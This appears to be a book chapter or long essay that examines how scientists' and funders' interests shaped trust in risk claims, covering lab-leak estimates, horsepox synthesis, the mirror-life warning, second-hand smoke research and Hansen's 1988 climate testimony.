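In December 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, tried to quantify the danger. Records from American high-containment laboratories suggested about two accidental infections a year for every 1,000 laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two figures gives a probability of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that one laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year. Depending on how deadly the virus proved, they estimated an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

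Fouchier replied in 2015 that these averages did not describe his laboratory. His staff were specially trained and vaccinated, worked behind extra barriers and would go into quarantine after an accident. He estimated the yearly chance that a virus would escape and spread at far below one in a billion, at least 100,000 times lower than the low end of his critics' range.

Neither side accepted the other's figure as a neutral calculation, and each had a visible stake. Lipsitch and Inglesby had called for a moratorium in the title of their paper. Earlier that year, *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) had argued that such experiments were acceptable only if nobody could get the same benefits more safely. Fouchier was vouching for his own laboratory and line of research.

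Most of the gap comes from two inputs, which a reader can examine without judging anyone's motives. One is the accident record. An average across many laboratories, most of them working on other organisms, may well overstate the danger at a very careful one. The other is how much each precaution reduces the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four precautions each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four will fail in one accident out of 10,000. But a worker who does not notice an exposure will miss both treatment and quarantine, so all four could fail much more often than that. Fouchier's estimate was more sensitive to this problem because it relied on several precautions.

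The NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to make a separate assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the firm put the yearly chance of an accident in such research anywhere in the United States causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. If 20 laboratories did the work (an invented number), the low end would be one in a million per laboratory, still 1,000 times Fouchier's ceiling. Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would imply 0.2% to 2% for the same 20 laboratories. On that assumption, the firm's estimate fell between those of the two sides but much nearer to the critics'. The NIH had its own interest because it had funded the ferret experiments, yet the assessment it paid for gave Fouchier's figure little support.

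Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, drew on their firm's work for that assessment to call for more basic research on laboratory safety. Founding members of the US advisory board later gave a different reason for the deadlock. They write in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that informed people often could not agree because weighing risks against benefits involves questions of value. That explains disagreement over how much risk a better vaccine would justify, but not a 100,000-fold gap between estimates of how often a laboratory accident starts a pandemic. That question is factual, and better accident records could narrow the gap.

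The funding stop ended in December 2017, when the US health department published a framework for reviewing such experiments. According to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, journalists reported in January 2019 that the department had approved new experiments without telling the public. People who had distrusted the flu researchers' assurances now had reason to distrust the review too.

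### Horsepox

David Evans's team at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, an apparently extinct virus that belongs to the same family as smallpox but poses little danger to people. Evans said he had done it partly to end the argument over whether a laboratory could rebuild a poxvirus, a question that one success was enough to answer.

He also had commercial funding for the work from Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which announced in March 2017 that it was developing a smallpox vaccine from horsepox. The company's chief executive, Seth Lederman, co-authored the scientific paper, published in January 2018.

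Evans had already described the work to the World Health Organization (WHO) advisory committee on smallpox research in November 2016. The committee noted in its report that the project had not needed exceptional skill, much money or much time. WHO members have argued for decades over whether to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox, in Russia and the United States, and both sides could cite the result. If a laboratory can rebuild the virus, destroying the stocks offers less protection, but keeping them also matters less, because scientists who needed the virus later could make it again.

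In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) argued that synthetic biology could now probably be used to make any virus. They accepted that the work had implications for smallpox and said this made it especially relevant to the agencies responsible for keeping the disease eradicated.

Critics thought the horsepox synthesis proved little, because scientists had rebuilt the much smaller poliovirus in 2002 and a WHO expert group had concluded in 2015 that someone could recreate smallpox. They also thought the paper revealed too much about the method. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, wrote that publication lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that the claimed benefits did not justify this.

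These complaints are compatible. Critics could hold that the paper revealed little new about whether such a virus can be made, but a good deal about how to make one. A government needs only the first kind of knowledge, while someone who wants to make the virus needs the second. Evans's best answer is that officials do not always act on what experts believe is possible, and that an existing virus is harder to dismiss than a forecast.

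The funder's interest mattered mostly for judging the benefits. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. If he is right, the vaccine did not justify the risk, and a company's hopes for a product helped get a dangerous precedent published. He did not dispute that the team had made the virus. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, took a more balanced view and used the controversy to examine how hard it is to forecast risks and benefits. Gronvall worked at the same Johns Hopkins centre as Inglesby, so a reader could not have predicted either one's verdict from their employer.

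The episode therefore damaged trust in the team's judgement but not in its finding. Inglesby's demand for stronger oversight even depended on the finding being true, because a false claim would not have lowered any hurdle.

### The mirror life warning

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but all known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror organism would be made entirely of molecules with the opposite handedness.

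In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) called on the world not to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, which could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The 38 scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away.

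Their evidence, set out in a separate 299-page technical report, was indirect, because nobody can test the central claim directly without making the organism that the scientists want to prevent. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse mention that mice injected with mirror proteins made no detectable antibodies, and that people with a rare defect in a relevant part of the immune system seldom live past age ten. They also point out that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report.

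Some signatories of the mirror life warning had earlier wanted to make mirror bacteria. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a 2019 meeting at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as a project for the US National Science Foundation to support. John Glass, who attended, recalled that everybody "thought this was cool". Kate Adamala, the warning's first author, shared in the grant that followed. Glass later said the arguments about the risks had made him feel ill, because he realised that 20 years of his work could be leading to a catastrophe.

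But the worry had started elsewhere. The foundation Open Philanthropy had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and in 2019 it began to fund work by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who later co-authored the classroom exercise with chatbots. Esvelt took his concerns about mirror life to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, in 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. By late 2023 a larger group was trying to refute the hypothesis, and a scientist from the foundation went with Relman to persuade Glass.

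The group was open about its policy aims. Before publication, members briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and several governments. In the article, they asked for a ban on research intended to create mirror bacteria, steps to prevent anyone from producing a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and possible monitoring of purchases of the ingredients. The requests Anthropic published with its blackmail results were far milder.

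Most early reactions were still respectful. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that "38 prominent biologists" had issued a dire warning. In Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science* (2024), the biologist Alfonso Valencia called the appeal "far from sensationalism - nothing like the AI debate".

Víctor de Lorenzo, a Spanish biotechnologist, was less impressed. He described a "firefighter-pyromaniac paradox", in which a scientist draws attention to his field by lighting a fire, warning about it and then offering to lead the effort to put it out. The comparison partly fits, because the signatories did go on to help lead the response. But they gave their warning before any harm had occurred, and asked for an end to the work that could cause it. De Lorenzo also complained that nearly all of them were American or in the American orbit. The group included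 scientists working in Brazil, China, India, Japan and Singapore, though their inclusion does not show how much influence they had.

### What institutions did next

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at Asilomar, California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. Two signatories of the original warning wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026,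 a UN scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could enable a wider range of people to try to make a mirror microbe.

Little of this is binding. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that Britain's main research funder only added mirror life to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told its author he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not yet imposed a moratorium on deliberate attempts to create mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advised American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties early because they take so long.

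These responses are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Matthew Nicotra signed the original warning and co-wrote the American strategy. The National Academies in Washington held their workshop on the subject at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the warning's authors helped to found and that Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) helps to finance. The workshop did not simply endorse the warning, because the National Academies' summary records calls for research to narrow the gap between experts' assessments of the risk. But the endorsements draw heavily on a single analysis, and none of them is a fresh test of it.

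### The dissenters

The most detailed objection came from Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025) wrote in *Nature* that mirror organisms lay "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group had needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016, the group had also been working on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery cells use to make proteins, and was still years from finishing.

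Zhu declared competing interests, and tighter rules could stop his ribosome project, so he has a reason to make mirror life sound far off. But he is also one of the few people who know from experience how hard the chemistry is, and scientists do not usually publicize how slowly their own projects are going.

Zhu's account is compatible with the signatories' estimate of at least a decade, but they disagree about when to act. Zhu would wait until someone builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, and expects there to be time for new rules afterwards. Sebastian Oehm, one of the signatories, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that it is a mistake to draw the line just before the final bad outcome. Neither man can know how long it would take to get from an ordinary cell to a mirror one. Zhu's plan would work if it took ten years, but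 could fail if it took two, since governments can easily spend two years negotiating.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the danger itself. He points to animal studies in which short mirror peptides provoked strong immune responses, and to common antibiotics that do not depend on handedness. McCarty and Moorhouse accept that some existing drugs, such as ciprofloxacin, should work, but nobody could treat every wild plant and insect with them. The immune question is more open. Some sugars on the surface of ordinary cells already exist in both forms, so immune systems may be better prepared than experiments on mirror proteins alone suggest. Fady's centre is offering grants to study this without making mirror bacteria, even though evidence of a strong immune response would weaken its case for a moratorium.

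### Why the warning was welcome

The obvious explanation is that the signatories gave something up, but only some of the 38 did. On Wood's account, listeners should be more willing to believe people who ask for a ban on something they had wanted to build. Inglesby and Esvelt, however, had both criticised the horsepox paper, so a reader who knew their history would have expected them to sign.

The signatories' sacrifice was also limited. They asked for no new restrictions on mirror-image drugs and wanted most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue. Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, and Michael Kay, another signatory, is an expert on mirror-image drugs. The signatories gave up a distant goal and kept the parts of the field most likely to make money. The flu researchers of 2012 had stopped work already under way, arguably a larger sacrifice at the time, but it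 earned them little trust because they also decided when to start again.

The range of fields does more to support the claim itself than a sacrifice, which is evidence only of sincerity. Glass recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first assumed that antibodies could deal with a mirror microbe as they do with any other shape. He changed his mind after working through the earlier steps by which the body detects an invader. A group that includes chemists, immunologists and ecologists is more likely to catch such mistakes. Breadth probably helped the reception too, since a reporter looking for an outside expert would have found many of the best-known ones already among the authors.

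Even so, I think the lack of an opposing industry best explains the welcome, because opinion divided where the proposals threatened someone's work. Hardly anyone defends making mirror bacteria. Oehm says mirror molecules are "very useful and not very dangerous", and the bacteria the reverse, so almost nobody would lose anything from a ban on the bacteria. People disagree more about mirror ribosomes, which Adamala regards as a natural place to draw the line and Zhu wants for making drugs. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, says in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early". Adamala's past and her colleagues' expertise are the same in both disputes, yet there is agreement only about the bacteria.

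The comparison is imperfect because the case against mirror ribosomes is also weaker on its merits. They have plausible medical uses and cannot reproduce by themselves, so a disinterested scientist might well accept the ban on mirror bacteria and reject the one on ribosomes. The authors also did much to limit opposition by exempting mirror-image drugs from the start. Open Philanthropy's role drew strong suspicion in the dispute over open AI models but little attention here, perhaps because few people had a product or project that gave them a reason to look for it.

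## Second-hand smoke research and the tobacco industry

Hardly anyone stood to lose money from a ban on mirror bacteria, but research on second-hand smoke threatened one of the world's richest industries, because evidence that smoke killed bystanders would justify banning smoking in workplaces, bars and restaurants. Cigarette companies paid scientists to dispute this evidence, and some of the researchers who produced it openly campaigned for bans, so readers had reason to suspect both sides.

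### Reviews by authors with industry ties

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California published a study in *JAMA* of 106 articles that reviewed the health effects of passive smoking. In 39 of them (37%), the authors concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Authors with tobacco industry ties had written 29 of those 39 (74%). They reached that conclusion in 29 of their 31 reviews (94%), while other authors did so in ten of 75 (13%).

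Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Only industry ties predicted a finding of no harm, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it does not. Before the adjustments, the odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94. BMJ's news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported the adjusted odds ratio as "88 times more likely". Authors with ties were actually about seven times as likely as the rest to find no harm (94% against 13%), which is still a large difference.

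The correlation does not show that money changed anyone's mind, since the companies may have hired people who already doubted the danger. It also cannot show which group was right, because the table could look the same if passive smoking were harmless and most independent reviewers were prejudiced against cigarettes.

A reader could learn little from an industry-linked review that found no harm from passive smoking. Suppose a reader thinks passive smoking is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and that authors with industry ties will find no harm 94% of the time if it is harmful and 99% of the time if it is not (the 99% is invented). One such review lowers the probability of harm from 50% to about 49%. If independent authors find no harm 13% of the time when there is harm and 87% of the time when there is none, one review from them that finds no harm lowers it from 50% to 13%. It was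 therefore reasonable to discount the industry's reviews, whether the companies had bought the reviewers' opinions or had chosen reviewers who already held them.

Many readers could not do so because three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them. Internal company documents, made public through litigation, later showed that industry lawyers had helped decide which research to pursue and that the companies had kept unfavourable results from the public. This large-scale selective reporting was a much stronger reason for suspicion than a funder's known opinions, which made up most of the critics' case against the foundation that funded the AI biosecurity papers.

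The industry's consultants could still make good points. P. N. Lee, a British statistician, argued for years that the apparent link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer came from bias. Most studies took women who had never smoked and compared those married to smokers with those married to non-smokers. Smokers tend to marry each other, and some tell researchers they have never smoked, so a few smokers wrongly counted as never-smokers among the smokers' wives could create a false link. But non-smokers' wives also breathe smoke at work and elsewhere, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of any real effect.

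*Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986) suggested that passive smoking might raise the risk of lung cancer by about 20% to 50%. Lee and his colleagues had calculated a pooled figure of about 30%, so the dispute was about how to interpret it. Peto and Doll pointed out that bias could understate the risk as well as exaggerate it, and that Lee's team had mentioned only biases that would exaggerate it. Lee's argument was weaker because of this omission, not because of who his clients were.

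In a review with the same title as Lee's book, *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, Law (1993) called it misleading that the book did not disclose Lee's work for the tobacco industry. Five years later, when Lee disputed another pooled estimate in a letter titled *Passive smoking and lung cancer* (1998), the journal printed his consultancy beside his name.

### The EPA report

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen in *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (1992), which it formally issued in January 1993. The report estimated that second-hand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers.

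The agency had two main arguments. The first was that smoking causes lung cancer even at low doses, that second-hand smoke contains many of the same carcinogens, and that non-smokers absorb it. The agency considered this argument sufficient by itself for the classification. The second drew on 30 studies of women who had never smoked. Pooling the 11 American studies gave a relative risk of 1.19, meaning that women married to smokers developed lung cancer 19% more often than women married to non-smokers.

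The agency printed a 90% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.35 around that estimate. Researchers more often use a 95% interval, which is wider. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, so checking whether its lower end is above 1 amounts to a one-tailed test, which looks only for an increase in risk. EPA argued in *Setting the Record Straight* (1994) that a one-tailed test was appropriate because nobody expected smoke to protect people from cancer.

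The EPA had used a 95% interval in its 1990 draft. Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist advising the panel that reviewed the report, objected in July 1992 that changing the method afterwards looked like an attempt to influence the result. *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, describes his objection and harshly criticizes the agency. The EPA replied that both public drafts had used one-tailed tests. Both accounts can be true, since the first draft could have combined one-tailed tests with 95% intervals. If so, the agency removed an inconsistency, but in the way that made its result look stronger.

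The agency had little need to change the confidence level. Recalculating from the published interval with the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.02 to 1.39, which still excludes 1. The change made the pooled American estimate look somewhat more secure than it was, and it gave opponents a simple story that a government agency had changed its standard to get the result it wanted.

The agency also had better evidence than the disputed estimate. In 24 of the 30 studies, smokers' wives had a higher risk. If passive smoking made no difference and each study were equally likely to err in either direction, 24 or more would find a higher risk only about once in 1,400 times. All 17 studies that measured the amount of exposure found a higher risk in the most exposed group. Chance is a poor explanation for these results, but a bias shared by all the studies could produce them. When the EPA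 claimed to be more than 99.9% certain that second-hand smoke increases the risk, it treated a calculation about chance as if it also ruled out bias. However, it had adjusted the results downwards for smokers who had been counted as non-smokers, and had found no sign that diet or five other factors explained the results.

Some of the EPA's summaries favored its conclusion more than the data justified. The agency reported that the four Chinese studies combined showed no association, then wrote in the next paragraph that all countries "showed evidence of increased risk". Its reason for setting aside two of the four was plausible, since they came from areas with severe indoor pollution from other sources. It later listed a study of Missouri women among those that supported its conclusion, although that study had found no increase in risk overall, only among the most heavily exposed. In Quillette's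 *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023), an epidemiologist who had worked on passive smoking complains that people treated studies from different countries as additional evidence of harm, even though the studies were often poor. The objection is valid for some of the 30 studies, but not for the whole case, which also rested on what was known about smokers.

### Two judges and a statute

Tobacco companies and growers sued the agency in June 1993. R.J. Reynolds's legal counsel told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the agency had "put politics over science". Another Reynolds lawyer accused it of cherry-picking data. The companies had an obvious interest in making that accusation, but it was partly right.

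In July 1998 Judge William Osteen, of the federal court in North Carolina, largely agreed with them. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998), he held that the agency had publicly committed itself to a conclusion before the research began, left out nearly half of the available studies and changed its method to get a statistically significant result. He also found that it had broken the Radon Gas and Indoor Air Quality Research Act of 1986, under which it wrote the report, because the act required an advisory group that included industry and the agency had consulted only its own Science Advisory Board. Osteen struck out the first six chapters, which contained the findings on lung cancer, but left the chapters on children's illnesses in place.

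The procedural finding is the easiest to accept. An industry representative would probably have raised every objection that later came up in court, and the agency could have answered them in the report. The companies did have some input, since the public could comment on two drafts and the agency thanked Lee among the people who had supplied material or advice. But the statute required a committee with industry representation, and public comment did not meet that requirement.

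The charge that the agency reached its conclusion in advance is harder to assess. In 1986 both the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, and the National Research Council had concluded that second-hand smoke can cause lung cancer. An agency that began with those two reviews had good reason to expect the same answer. Osteen thought it circular to assume harm, relax the statistical test because of that assumption, and then present the result as confirmation. His criticism of the test is sound, because evidence about smokers should count only once, but it does not weaken that evidence.

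The agency had also mostly set aside studies of exposure at work or in childhood, concentrating on wives because they formed the largest and most uniform body of data. This choice was defensible and openly stated, but Osteen was not persuaded that the agency had explained it properly. He also held that the agency's usual method would not have shown a significant association. The published interval suggests otherwise, at least for the pooled American estimate.

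An appeals court vacated Judge Osteen's ruling in December 2002 without deciding who was right about the science. Judge Widener (2002), in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA*, reasoned that courts can review an agency's action only if it has direct legal consequences. The Radon Act forbade the EPA to regulate anything under the Act's authority, so the report bound nobody and Osteen had no power to hear the case. *Federal Court Ruling Upholding EPA…*, an announcement by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, gave the impression that the EPA had won on the science. A reader who had seen only the industry's accounts of the 1998 ruling could have been equally sure that a court had disproved the danger.

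Guessing at the judges' sympathies would not have helped predict these rulings. Osteen, who sat in a tobacco-growing state, had ruled in 1997 that the Food and Drug Administration could regulate cigarettes. Widener smoked all his life and grew tobacco on his farm, according to Schachtman Law, and died of lung cancer in 2007.

### "Sound science"

The lawsuit was only part of the industry's response. In 1993 a public relations firm working for Philip Morris set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which presented itself as a broad alliance against the misuse of science in government. Ong and Glantz described the campaign in 2001, using the company's documents. The coalition worked on many issues besides tobacco, which made its main sponsor less conspicuous. Philip Morris also promoted standards of "good epidemiology" under which regulators would give little weight to relative risks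 below 2.

A rule that dismissed relative risks below a fixed threshold would have let people reject the EPA's figure of 1.19 without examining it. Bias can more easily produce a small relative risk than a large one, which made the rule sound reasonable. But it ignored that a small increase in risk from a common exposure can kill many people, and that a weak association deserves more weight when there is a known mechanism and the risk rises with the dose.

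Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, was a prominent campaigner for smoking bans, but sceptics have little need to discount his account of the industry for that reason, because the documents are public and anyone can check his quotations. The coalition had tried to prevent its own audience from making a similar check. Listeners who thought its members were disinterested scientists could not allow for the sponsor's interest, and the coalition also encouraged them to be suspicious of the EPA's interests.

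The press was receptive to doubt even before the coalition existed. Of 272 newspaper and magazine articles about passive smoking research published between 1981 and 1994, 62% concluded that the research was controversial, and tobacco representatives appeared in about half of the newspaper articles. Some controversy did exist, but the share of sceptics in print was a poor guide to the evidence because the tobacco industry was paying so many of them.

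Later evidence supported the agency's main conclusion. A large American study published in 1994 found a significantly higher risk of lung cancer among non-smoking women exposed at home, at work or in social settings, and the risk rose with exposure. The study was only a partly independent test, because its first three years of data had already carried more weight than any other study in the agency's American estimate. The U.S. Surgeon General (2006) concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and coronary heart disease in non-smoking adults, and put the increase in lung cancer risk from living with a smoker at 20–30%, slightly above the EPA's estimate of 19%.

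The size of the risk is still uncertain. *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, a 2024 review that used deliberately conservative methods, notes "the high degree of inconsistency" among studies and rates the evidence as weak, but reaffirms that the exposure is harmful. Although the hazard the agency described was real, its handling of the procedure and the statistics gave the companies a true complaint to repeat, which was much more respectable than the conclusion they wanted people to draw from it.

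### Sixteen fewer heart attacks

Anti-smoking campaigners were also too ready to accept numbers that suited them. In June 2002 Helena, Montana, banned smoking in workplaces and public places, but opponents got a court to suspend the ban six months later. Two local doctors, Richard Sargent and Robert Shepard, worked with Glantz to compare heart attack admissions at the area's only heart hospital during the ban with those in other years.

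The researchers announced their result at a conference in April 2003, a year before the paper appeared. *Six-month public smoking ban slashes heart attack rate in community* (2003), a press release from Glantz's university, UCSF, put the fall in heart attack admissions at "nearly 60 percent". It also reported that admissions fell from just under seven a month to less than four, which is closer to 43%. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids gave a figure of 55%. Glantz said in the UCSF release that protecting people from smoke "immediately starts saving lives" and that the work raised the stakes in debates over smoking laws.

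In the published paper, *Reduced incidence of admissions for myocardial infarction associated with public smoking ban*, Sargent, Shepard and Glantz (2004) reported a 40% fall in heart attack admissions among Helena residents, from an average of 40 in the same months of other years to 24 during the six months of the ban. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 0.3 to 31.7 admissions, or under 1% to 79%. Admissions from outside the city rose from an average of 12.4 to 18, though this could easily have been chance. Heart attack admissions at the hospital as a whole fell by about 20%.

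The paper was worded much more cautiously than the publicity. Sargent and colleagues wrote that such laws "may be associated with" a rapid effect, and acknowledged that they had not measured anyone's exposure to smoke and that something else might explain the change. Reason's *Would You Believe 40 Percent?* contrasts this wording with the certainty expressed the year before. *How acute and reversible are the cardiovascular risks of secondhand smoke?* (Pechacek and Babb, 2004), a commentary printed with the study, called the results "provocative".

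A strength of the design was that it covered the period after the court suspended the ban. Admissions rose again then, which a steady decline from some other cause would not easily explain. But a half-year with unusually few admissions would have produced the same pattern, because the next year would probably have been closer to the average whether or not people were smoking in bars.

Kabat criticised the study in a letter to the journal. He had already co-written a study of passive smoking that the tobacco industry had partly funded. Glantz (2004), in *Effect of public smoking ban in Helena, Montana*, replied that Kabat was making "the usual arguments of scientists who have worked with the tobacco industry" and had failed to disclose his ties. The complaint about disclosure was fair, but it did not answer the criticism. Kabat had raised a similar concern about method in 1992, as an adviser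 to the EPA's reviewers.

Glantz also answered the substance of the criticism, arguing that small numbers make an effect harder to detect, so finding a significant one was a strength. This is a common mistake, because a small study that reaches significance is likely to exaggerate the effect, even if it has no other flaws. Helena's confidence interval was so wide that a fall had to reach about 16 admissions, or 39%, to count as significant. If the true effect of the ban had been 10%, a study of this size would have found a significant fall only about 7% of the time, and would then have overstated the effect roughly fourfold.

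The size of the fall was also hard to explain biologically. Sargent and colleagues argued that second-hand smoke raises the risk of a heart attack by about 30%, and that 30% of 40.5 admissions is 12, well within their interval. But if exposure multiplies a risk by 1.3, ending it removes 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of the heart attacks among exposed people. About 62% of the patients, or 25 of the usual 40, were not current smokers. Even if all of them had been exposed before the ban and none after it, the ban would have prevented about six of their heart attacks. For the fall to reach 13, every smoker in Helena would also have had to quit and immediately get the full benefit, a halving of risk that normally takes a year. If half of the non-smokers had been exposed and a tenth of the smokers had quit, the expected fall would be about four admissions, or 9%.

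Some scientists doubted even the 30%. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, James Enstrom, Kabat's co-author on the industry-funded study, quotes the statistician John Bailar. Bailar found it hard to believe that second-hand smoke could raise heart risk a third as much as smoking does, when the ratio for lung cancer was far smaller. The usual answer is that blood platelets and arteries react strongly to low doses of smoke. If Bailar was right, the expected effect in Helena would have been even smaller.

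Sullum points out in *Miracle in Helena* that Sargent and Shepard had campaigned for the ban. Health charities had also helped fund the study through a project called ProtectMontanaKids. The paper named the funders but declared no competing interests, and Glantz declared none in the reply accusing Kabat of concealment. At the time, a competing interest usually meant a financial one, but a doctor who has campaigned for a law also has a reason to hope that it works. People who favoured bans had for years suspected the industry's reviews of this kind of bias, but many of them repeated the Helena figure without considering whether it had the same problem.

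### Larger populations

Researchers could soon study smoking bans that covered whole countries. Pell and colleagues reported in 2008 that admissions for heart attacks and related conditions at nine Scottish hospitals fell by 17% after Scotland's ban, compared with 4% over the same period in England, which did not yet have one. Sims and colleagues (2010) attributed a 2.4% fall in emergency heart attack admissions, about 1,200 fewer in a year, to England's later ban, after allowing for the existing downward trend. Many English workplaces had already restricted smoking, so the ban may have changed less in England.

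In 2009 Lightwood and Glantz pooled the available studies and estimated that heart attacks fell 17% one year after a smoking ban, less than half the fall Glantz had reported from Helena. An expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that year that bans reduce heart attacks, but thought the studies too varied to say by how much. Pooling doesn't correct for small studies being published because their results are striking, so 17% may still be too high.

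Shetty and colleagues (2011) tested that possibility with records from across the United States. They found no significant short-term fall in heart attack admissions or deaths after smoking bans. When they split their data into small comparisons like those in earlier papers, large increases after a ban were about as common as large decreases. A doctor in a town with a large increase would have had little reason to write it up, and a campaign group would have had no reason to publicise it.

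Helena's 40% was almost certainly far too high an estimate of a smoking ban's effect. The better national studies are consistent with anything from no measurable short-term effect to a fall in the teens, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none. A small benefit would still be worth having, and the case for bans never depended on Helena, because the evidence on long-term exposure was older and stronger. Sullum distinguished the Helena claim from the broader question of harm, calling the claim preposterous "even if you accept the anti-smoking movement's claims about secondhand smoke".

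### The retraction of 2020

Glantz later studied electronic cigarettes. In 2019 he and Dharma Bhatta reported in the *Journal of the American Heart Association* that American adults who used them every day had about twice the odds of having had a heart attack. The data came from a national survey that asked people whether they had ever had a heart attack, so some might have had one before they first used an e-cigarette, perhaps taking up vaping afterwards to stop smoking.

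Brad Rodu, a University of Louisville professor whose research had tobacco industry funding, examined the survey records and reported that most of the e-cigarette users who had heart attacks had them before they started vaping. He asked the journal to retract the paper, and it did so in February 2020. The editors said the peer reviewers had asked about the timing of the heart attacks and the published analysis had not fully addressed it. The editors had asked Bhatta and Glantz for a new analysis, but the two no longer had access to the data and could not supply it by the deadline, so the editors considered the conclusion unreliable.

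Glantz stood by the paper. He said a supplementary analysis had already addressed the problem by counting only heart attacks from 2007 onwards, when e-cigarettes were becoming available in the United States. He also said the journal had given in to pressure from e-cigarette interests. There was pressure, and Rodu's funding was a good reason to check his count. But the supplementary analysis could not solve the problem, because someone who had a heart attack in 2009 and began vaping in 2012 would still have counted as a case.

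## Climate warnings: Hansen's 1988 testimony and weather attribution studies

Scientists with a policy aim also shaped how the American public first heard about global warming. On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a US Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. The senators who invited him wanted to change energy policy, and Hansen wanted press coverage.

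### A hearing planned for summer

Hansen had testified to Congress in 1986 and again in November 1987, with little effect. Afterwards he told Senate staff that nobody would pay attention to a hearing on warming in cool weather. Several accounts agree on this, including his own in a 2000 interview, quoted in the source notes to the book *The Parrot and the Igloo*. The next hearing took place during a severe drought, with Washington at about 100°F. In *1988*, a draft memoir chapter, Hansen (2021) recalls phoning an ally the day before to ensure good coverage, because he was going to make "a pretty strong statement". Senator Timothy Wirth read the statement and moved him up to first witness.

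The more famous stories are less reliable. In 2007 Wirth told PBS that his team had opened the windows the night before the hearing so that the air conditioning would not work. He later withdrew the story, and the Washington Post reported in 2015 that the timetable for a bill had set the date. *The Parrot and the Igloo* favors Wirth's first version, partly because the climatologist Stephen Schneider wrote in 1989 that Wirth chose the anniversary of the hottest day ever recorded in Washington. Schneider's book shows that the story about the date is old, but the city's record of 106°F was set in July and August, not June. *Of loaded dice and heated arguments* (O'Donnell, 2000) repeats another version, in which Wirth waited for a scorching forecast and then called the hearing. That conflicts with a date picked months ahead.

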